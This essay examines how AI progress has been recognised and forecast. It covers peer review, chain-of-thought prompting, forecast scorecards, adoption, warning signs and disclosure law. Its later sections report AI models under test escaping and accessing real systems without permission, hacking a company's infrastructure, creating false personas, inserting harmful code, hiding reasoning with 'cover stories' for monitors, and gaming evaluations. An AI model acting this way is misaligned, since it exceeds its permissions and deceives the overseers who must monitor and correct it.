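NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, accepted the transformer paper as a poster, the usual category for accepted papers, and gave the GPT-3 paper one of three best-paper awards. Two experiments at the conference suggest that such decisions depend heavily on chance.

In 2014 the NeurIPS program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, though with so few papers the true share could be anywhere from 38 to 62 percent.

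Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 23 percent of them. If each committee had instead run a lottery that accepted a paper with probability p, they would have disagreed about a share

2 × p × (1 − p)

of the papers. With the actual acceptance rate of 22.7 percent, that comes to 35.1 percent. The reviewers therefore beat a lottery, but only by about a third.

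The two committees did worse at picking the best work. One marked 29 papers as worthy of a talk or special mention, the other marked 25, and only 3 papers were on both lists. Random selection would have produced about one match (29 × 25 ÷ 882 = 0.8). Of the 51 papers that at least one committee marked, the other committee rejected 26.

To check whether reviewers' judgments predicted later influence, Cortes and Lawrence also counted how many citations the 2014 papers had received seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Reviewers had also been asked whether the work might have a major impact, which is close to the question of early recognition. Their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, and so accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation. Reviewers'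 confidence in their own verdicts correlated more strongly with citations, at 0.25, possibly because they felt surer about clearly written papers, which other scientists also found easier to use.

Cortes and Lawrence then traced 680 of the rejected papers and found a correlation of 0.22 between review score and citations. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

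The result is a little less damning than it sounds. Accepted papers had all scored well, which makes them harder to rank against each other. Reviewers also judge whether work is correct, which has little to do with whether it becomes popular. And a rejection doesn't mean that the field ignored a paper, since at least 427 of the rejected papers appeared at other conferences or in journals. AI researchers can read about a new method online and try it the same week. This seems to be how the transformer spread, and the committee's opinion of it made little difference.

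### Abilities that people found after release

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a "research preview". It had a million users after five days, which the podcast *The Last Invention* contrasts with the more than three years Netflix needed. The comparison favors ChatGPT because it was free, but the public clearly recognized it at once.

Specialists were less impressed with ChatGPT. LeCun, by then at Meta, said in January 2023 that the techniques behind it were not particularly innovative. He was right about the techniques. OpenAI had been selling developers access to similar models for months, and ChatGPT differed mainly in that it was trained for conversation and anyone could use it. Altman later said he had expected an outside developer to build something like it first. Thousands of people had access to the models needed to build the most successful AI product yet, but did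 not see that conversation would be the models' main use. Google's managers treated ChatGPT as an emergency within weeks of its release, and less than a year after the release, 28 countries sent representatives to an AI safety summit in Britain.

ChatGPT was a new use for abilities that people already knew about. A latent capability, by contrast, is something a released model can do that its makers and users have not yet discovered. The standard example is step-by-step, or chain-of-thought, prompting. A language model asked to answer an arithmetic puzzle immediately must produce the result in its next few words. If the prompt leads it to write out the intermediate steps, it can use each step to predict the next, and so work on a long problem in short pieces.

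Some hobbyists noticed in the summer of 2020 that GPT-3 did better at arithmetic when prompted to work step by step. Researchers at Google led by Jason Wei published the first systematic demonstration in January 2022, more than a year and a half after GPT-3 came out. Their prompts included worked examples, but that May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that these were unnecessary. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to each question raised the score of one of OpenAI's models on a test of school mathematics problems from 10.4 to 40.7 percent, with no change to the model itself. Anyone who tested its mathematical ability in the usual way in early 2022 would have got about a quarter of the score it could have reached with a better prompt.

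More recent gains come mostly from scaffolds. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes a scaffold as a program that takes an ordinary model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to create helper agents. Competitions in predicting world events offer a way to measure what scaffolds add. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, the top five scaffolded entries in a tournament in the fall of 2025 beat their unscaffolded versions by 5 to 11 points per question. Plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the scaffolds were worth

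5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 6 months to 11 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 12 months

of ordinary progress, and the review settles on nine. In November 2026 Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put plain ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialized forecasting systems.

Not all of that was latent in the models, since a scaffold may give a model a search engine that supplies new information. The same review reports that the choice of model still matters most. Skill in using models also matters a great deal. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a tournament that summer, a team of the ten best AI entries scored almost the same as a team of ten professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 entries fell 12 points per question short. Someone who judged the state of AI by a typical entry would have greatly underestimated what it could do.

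### Forecasts against results

Written forecasts are better evidence than early reactions, because a forecaster has to commit to a number. The largest set from before ChatGPT comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI, biology, climate or nuclear weapons, and others were "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. When the organizer, the Forecasting Research Institute, published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions.

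Four of the outcomes were AI results. Three were scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was that AI reached the gold-medal standard, in July 2025, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

| What happened | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance domain experts gave it |
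|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single outcome that a forecaster gave a 10 percent chance is weak evidence of a bad forecast, because such outcomes should happen one time in ten. Four unlikely outcomes are stronger evidence. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities for all four would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to about 1 in 500. The true odds were much less extreme, because faster AI progress in general would raise all four results. Even so, both groups clearly expected slower progress than occurred, and the experts' forecasts were closer.

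Their forecasts for some other technologies were too optimistic. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The experts' median forecast was $3.50 a kilogram, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

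In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that readers could have done well by reading their "six months" as six to eighteen.

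The table shows some of the forecasts he checked. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test. The task-length measure comes from METR, a group that tests AI models. It is the time a person would need for the longest task that AI completes 80 percent of the time.

| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
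| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
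| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | Solution published in September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters, but his figure for FrontierMath was still out of date within months. The last row is the most extreme case. In December 2024, the median researcher in a large survey put the event about 30 years away. Twenty-one months later, OpenAI published an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given the event a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

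Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI began to improve faster in 2024, and a year later it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster one continued. Extending the trend is good advice, but a forecaster must still decide which trend to extend. Second, he misread test scores. Low scores tend to grow by a steady factor, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20. If a score goes from 2 to 4 percent in a year, adding two points a year gives a forecast of 12 percent four years later, while doubling it each year gives 64.

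Most forecasters and researchers correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economy-wide output or employment by now. However, the sample of graded forecasts is narrow because it comes from a period of unusually fast progress, which favors anyone who always predicts fast progress. Company leaders may have done well for this reason, as Kahn and Wiener did on computers.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, described AI overtaking human researchers within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable parts of the scenario were arriving at about 65 percent of the predicted speed, and they later raised that estimate to about 75 percent. At 75 percent, something the scenario put a year away takes 16 months. But its revenue forecast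 was too low. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to Todd.

The most publicized predictions have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers eleven of them, and only one of the five with a known outcome had come true by September 2026. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was wrong. The correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance. The site deliberately picks highly publicized predictions, so this record is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

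Researchers have also been revising their forecasts, which suggests they think their earlier ones were wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares two large surveys of AI researchers, from 2022 and 2023. The median date by which respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in that one year, during which ChatGPT came out. The median date for the full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. The direction of these changes is more believable than the dates, because the 69-year gap between the two 2023 answers is hard to make sense of and rewording a question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

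Professional forecasters misjudged how soon AI would do their job. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver thought AI was 10 to 15 years from matching the best of them, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that year that the best models still could not compete, but changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that claims of equality rest on a comparison with superforecasters who worked mostly alone in July 2024. That objection does not apply to the tournament Wilson describes, in which professionals competed live. Their lead over the best AI team shrank from 20 points per question in the spring of 2025 to 0.26 in the summer of 2026, a difference that could be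 due to chance. Cowen's estimate was therefore much closer than Silver's, although four of the ten professionals still beat every AI entry.

### Adoption and the boom

AI has spread faster than earlier inventions whose adoption economists have measured. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) cite a Gallup survey in which 40 percent of American employees said they used AI at work, up from about 20 percent in 2023. They add that the internet took around five years to reach a level of use AI reached in two. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread from American cities to farms.

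These comparisons are limited because AI arrived on computers and phones that people already owned, and because Gallup's 40 percent includes employees who use it only a few times a year. The 5.7 percent of work tasks in Todd's table is a better measure of how much work AI was helping with. Appel and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, but they publish their data.

One analysis of a million conversations with Claude divided each country's share of use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with average use scores 1. Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.6, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Richer countries use Claude more, as they did electricity and cars, so the low scores for India and Nigeria are weak evidence that people there have failed to notice AI.

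Between the end of 2024 and August 2025, the share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a whole task rose from 27 to 39 percent. Among businesses that connected Claude to their own software, 77 percent of use was automation of this general kind. Appel and colleagues can't tell whether the share rose because the models improved or because people learned to trust them. If it was trust, some of the new use relied on abilities the models already had.

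Investment shows the same early recognition. Google paid $44 million in 2012 for a three-person company. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and a reported $10 billion in January 2023. In 2025 Goldfarb scored AI 8 out of 8 on the four conditions that he and Kirsch had found to make a bubble more likely: uncertainty about which companies would profit, publicly traded firms that depended on AI, many inexperienced investors, and an easily understood story about machines that do people's work. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* likewise describes inflated valuations and "AI washing" (labeling ordinary products as AI) alongside real breakthroughs.

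People can be overexcited about AI and underestimate it at the same time, because investors are betting on which companies will make money, while forecasters were predicting what the models would be able to do. The eToys shareholders were right about online shopping and lost everything. Revenue bears on both questions, and the record of revenue forecasts is mixed. The superforecasters were too low, while Todd thinks his own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high, though the outcome could still fall within his range.

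### Which mistake was most common

The table sorts the reactions by group, as for the older inventions.

| Milestone | Specialists | Firms and investors | Press and public | Governments | Main mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network (2012) | Debated it, then copied it within a year | Four companies bid within two months | Front-page news about deep learning | First major reports in 2016 and 2017 | Doubting, before 2012, that such networks could work well |
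| Transformer (2017) | Ordinary conference slot, wide use by 2018 | Google and OpenAI built on it within 16 months | Hardly noticed | Hardly noticed | Press did not see that it would matter |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Best-paper award, with some dissent | Microsoft licensed it within months | Covered, but few could try it | EU draft law had no rules for such models | Not seeing its main use |
| ChatGPT (2022) | Some saw little new in it | Rivals reacted within weeks | Recognized within days | International summit within a year | Not seeing how soon |

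Since 2012, few people have denied outright that AI matters, though some do. Timothy Lee, in his newsletter Understanding AI, describes sceptics who consider AI practically useless as well as overhyped. More often, people disagree about how much it matters. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in Farnam Street's *Why AI Isn't What You Think*, calls it the biggest thing since the iPhone, but no bigger than the iPhone. He has recognized AI by the definition used for older inventions, though he would not expect it to rival electricity.

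Errors about how a technology will be used are harder to count than errors about how fast it will advance, partly because people rarely write down the uses they expect. The developers who did not think of a chatbot made an error about use, as did the drafters of the European law. Questions in forecasting tournaments are mostly about when something will happen or how high a score will go. They can only reveal errors about speed, which is part of why there is so much evidence of those errors.

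Misjudging the speed of change still looks like the most common mistake, because it was made by so many groups that did not share methods or motives: superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, and a writer who was trying to be bullish. Since 2022 they have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, while prominent predictions about its effects on work have expected change too soon. In 2016 Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would read scans better than they did within five years, as quoted in Changelog's *What would it take for artificial intelligence to make real progress?* Eight months before ChatGPT came out in 2022, Marcus wrote in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that not one radiologist had lost a job to it. Hinton had earlier made the opposite mistake. He had worked on neural networks for decades,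 but according to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, he did not foresee how quickly they would start to improve around 2012.

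## Would warning signs of transformative AI be noticed in time?

Forecasters who misjudge the speed of AI can still recover if something reveals the error while there is time to act. People who worry about AI have argued since at least 2017 about whether that will happen. Some expect no warning sign clear enough to convince people, and others expect concern to grow with the evidence.

### The case that no alarm will sound

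Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wrote in 2017 that there is no fire alarm for AGI. He started from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. A student who was alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time. A student sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it 10 percent of the time. When three real students sat together, nobody reported it in five groups out of eight. If the three had each behaved as they would have alone, at least one would have spoken up in

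1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98 percent

of the groups.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that each student tried to look calm while watching the others, which falsely reassured them. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though most alarms are false, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect nothing like this for AI. The people closest to an invention often think it is decades away when it is two or three years away, as Wilbur Wright did in 1901. Yudkowsky also cites Fermi, who was more open-minded than Yudkowsky's account suggests. Not knowing how to do something feels the same two years before the solution as fifty years before. Most people also know less than the leading project, whose progress determines when the technology arrives.

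Researchers also judge future progress by how hard the work is with their current tools. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years ago the whole field could do only as much with neural networks as one graduate student could now do in a week, and the most common answer was five years. Experts always find their work hard, because nobody pays them to do what has become easy. The difficulty of their current work is therefore weak evidence of what will be hard in five years.

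At a conference, a panel of prominent researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers: a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored 50 to 60 percent on these puzzles. Within months a program reached about 70 percent, and others passed 90 percent in 2019.

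Finally, people can explain away any single achievement. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, the main lesson was that chess takes less general intelligence than people had thought, and a sceptic can say the same about whatever AI does next. Leading researchers had written that they would be convinced by seeing how to build AGI with their own tools, finding that their work no longer felt difficult, or meeting a machine that seemed really intelligent in conversation. Yudkowsky thought AGI would be more or less finished by the time any of these happened. He accepted that there would be evidence beforehand, but he ruled out a sign, even two years ahead, that everyone agreed on and that made it respectable to act.

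### The case that concern builds by degrees

Grace (2021), lead researcher at AI Impacts, agrees that people take fewer precautions because they are afraid of looking timid. But she doubts that people usually escape danger because of alarms, even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She suspects that students leave a dormitory when the alarm rings partly because the university will be angry if they don't, and partly because the noise is unbearable.

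In Grace's experience, people more often test each other's reactions. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another says yes, and a third gets up to look. Each remark makes the next one less embarrassing. She therefore expects concern about AI to rise gradually, more slowly than it should but without needing a single event to set it off.

She lists six risks that people took seriously without an obvious alarm: climate change, damage to the ozone layer, recombinant DNA, Covid, nuclear weapons and AI. In the ozone case, a few researchers worried first, the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis in 1976, and several countries then banned some uses of the chemicals responsible. A few biologists objected to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different organisms. Concern spread, and in 1975 researchers in the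 field met at Asilomar, California, to agree on precautions. Hiroshima was the nearest thing to an alarm, but Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

Like a collection of famous misses, her list suffers from selection bias, but in the opposite direction. She chose risks she knew something about, and a risk usually becomes well known because people grew concerned about it. Doctors warned against lead in gasoline in the 1920s, but the United States didn't begin to phase it out until the 1970s.

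The responses also came at very different speeds. Biologists held the Asilomar conference about two years after their first worries, whereas governments took thirteen years to agree on a treaty after the first warning about the ozone layer in 1974. The biologists were quick partly because the people who saw the danger also ran the experiments and could stop them.

### How the two views have fared since

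Yudkowsky was partly wrong about how AI leaders and researchers would react. He expected the heads of leading AI groups to keep writing articles against worry, and the average researcher to keep thinking of AGI as remote. Instead, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for binding regulation because "the risks are clearly here", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. Researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer during the year that included ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT partly served as a fire alarm because people had seen it and knew that others had too.

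He was closer to right about the evidence. Specialists still argue over what each new sign means, and no event has produced agreement about what to do. Respectable concern also falls far short of the agreed sign that he ruled out. He allowed, too, that signs might become blatant just before AGI arrived, and nobody knows yet how long before AGI the concern arose.

The events of 2026 fit Grace's account better. In February, AI insiders' warnings hardly registered in the White House and Congress, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that models under test had escaped and accessed real computer systems without permission (Fortune, 2026). In September, Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon publicly resigned over safety. By then, AI was a central issue in the midterm elections, according to The Philadelphia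 Inquirer (2026).

Seven months is quick for politics, but it may not be quick enough for AI. Suppose a warning sign appears four years before a dangerous ability would arrive if progress continued at the same pace. If progress then doubles in speed, the ability arrives in two years. The European Union took just over three years to turn its draft AI law into a final one. A legislature working at that speed would finish almost a year before the ability arrived at the original pace, but more than a year after it arrived at the doubled pace.

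### Would slow adoption leave time to respond?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), think missed signs matter less than this suggests. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and the slow changes people make in how they work. Hospitals and banks adopt new software cautiously because their mistakes can have serious consequences, and regulation slows them further. So they expect large economic effects to take decades, which would give society time to see problems and correct them. They want governments to build resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb and recover from failures, and they distrust drastic measures against speculative disasters.

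The history of adoption mostly supports them. American factories took about forty years to make good use of electric motors, and personal computers took 26 years to reach half of American homes. AI has spread faster but unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weekly users at 700 million or more. In some countries over half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 percent.

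However, slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. During internal testing, which involves no adoption by customers, OpenAI's agents hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also reports that Stanford researchers used AI to create a synthetic virus, and that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests. In some of these, models tried to set up false personas on the internet or to slip harmful code into open-source software. A single laboratory or criminal group could do serious damage with such abilities.

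AI research is another exception, because the developer is also the user, so there is almost no delay between inventing a method and using it. Anthropic does not need a hospital or regulator to approve its internal use of Claude, and by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to The Next Web.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that research also has bottlenecks, such as computing power for experiments, and that better test scores need not change much outside the laboratory. This is the main point in dispute. If they are right, the effects of faster AI research would still reach the rest of the economy slowly. If they are wrong about the bottlenecks, AI could become able to cause concentrated harm long before it had changed most workplaces, and the slow change there would be falsely reassuring.

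### Models that outsiders can't see

Historians can date reactions to a technology from its introduction, but AI companies now use their strongest models for some time before releasing them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November, from more than two dozen sources, that both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they had released. Many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. The sources said the models were difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

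Anonymous sources deserve some caution, since worried employees have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones. But part of the account is on the public record. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. The company called it a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks and had no plans to release it. It also told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to sell.

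Outsiders can sometimes learn something about such models from their results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Anyone could infer from the proof that Anthropic had a very strong mathematical model, but not whether it was equally good at breaking into computers.

Companies disclose more when they plan to release a model. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. In September it said that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold and that it would release the model broadly but at first give only trusted testers its strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI would have had less reason to explain any of this if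 it had kept Astra internal. Keeping models internal would reduce one kind of risk, though an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It would also remove the occasion on which outsiders now learn the most.

The Manhattan Project is an imperfect parallel because the public did not know the bomb existed, whereas AI companies announce stronger models but withhold the details.

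### What an outside evaluator saw at Anthropic

METR, whose task-length measure appears in many AI forecasts, has seen more of these details than most outsiders. In the second half of 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. They were confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help.

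The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the test scores, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and ordinary research is messier. The redactions also stop readers from judging the estimate for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could accelerate other developers. That is a reasonable motive, but stronger evidence of acceleration could be harder to publish because it would probably be more useful to competitors.

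The findings matter because Anthropic had set itself a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's safety policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than extra computing power. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

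In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. That version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the public wording was defensible but gave readers a poor idea of how close the company was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an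 amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Cotra also tried to work out how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from better software, with the rest coming from more computing power. If computing power grows as before and total progress doubles, software progress must speed up by a factor of

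(1 + s) ÷ s

which is 3 if s is one half and 2.5 if it is two thirds. She allows for a range of 2 to 3. Software progress in turn needs both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labor, so labor must become 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as productive. She raises this to about 10 because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

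Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is mild support at best. METR (2026) had complained in May that Anthropic's employee survey was too small and badly framed, and that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR agreed that the risk from the company's models automating research was then very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

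Still, one of the AI researchers interviewed about automated research had suggested watching for a tenfold gain as a sign. If Cotra's rough figure is right, that gain appeared in 2026, and outsiders could detect it only by applying a series of assumptions to a heavily redacted report. The faster progress had begun around October 2025, so the public waited about thirteen months for an independent estimate.

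METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report covered misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was again that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent it. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked. An outsider who read only the conclusion would have missed that the main reason for the low estimate was likely to stop applying as the models improved.

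The evaluators have access only when the companies choose to give it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for an earlier report. Each company could decide which of its private evidence became public, but none had editorial control. METR's website lists only American companies as past partners in such assessments. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish no safety framework, according to Axios, so there is much less information for judging the leading Chinese models.

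Testing is also becoming less reliable. According to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and find loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

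### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of this voluntary cooperation mandatory. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

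New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is little for companies of this size, so such laws probably work more through publicity and employees' reports than through fear of fines.

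Both laws cover accidents better than gradual change. Critical incidents under SB 53 include a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. A company that found its research had doubled in speed would have no incident to report. It might mention the speedup in its summary of internal risks, but that summary goes to state officials, not the public. Companies may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment, although they must explain why.

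Investors may learn more. Before its amended filing, Anthropic had told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. Securities law was not written with AI in mind, but it led to the disclosure of a warning sign that SB 53's incident rules would not have covered.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report takes no position on particular policies.

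It also illustrates the dilemma. Using evidence from before December 2025, it reports that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By April 2026, the figure on METR's measure had passed three hours. An annual review by more than 100 experts is a very good way to establish what everyone can accept, but at this pace part of it goes out of date within months.

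One way around the problem is to decide on a response before the evidence arrives. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these include promises to take a certain action if a model gains a certain capability. Grace's analysis of real fire alarms offers some support for this approach. She points out that fire alarms are social inventions. Someone who is in no danger writes the rule in advance, so people can follow it without looking frightened.

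AI companies' thresholds lack some of the features that make fire alarms work. Each company measures the warning signs itself, decides whether they cross the threshold, and has a financial interest in the answer. What a company must do once a threshold is crossed is also open to argument. In August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

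Governments can justify reporting rules and outside tests on weak evidence because these measures impose little burden. To justify halting training, they would need either stronger evidence or a belief that the possible harm is enormous.

### Noticing without acting

Most Americans have noticed that AI is moving fast. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

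These answers don't show that people have noticed the signs that worry specialists. Part of the backlash comes from the strain data centers put on local resources and from fear of higher electricity bills and lost jobs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A town that refuses a data center may slow the growth of computing power a little, but it does not affect what a company does with a model it already has. Poll respondents may be right that AI is important and still press for measures that miss the main danger, much as earlier observers saw that radio mattered but misjudged how it would be used.

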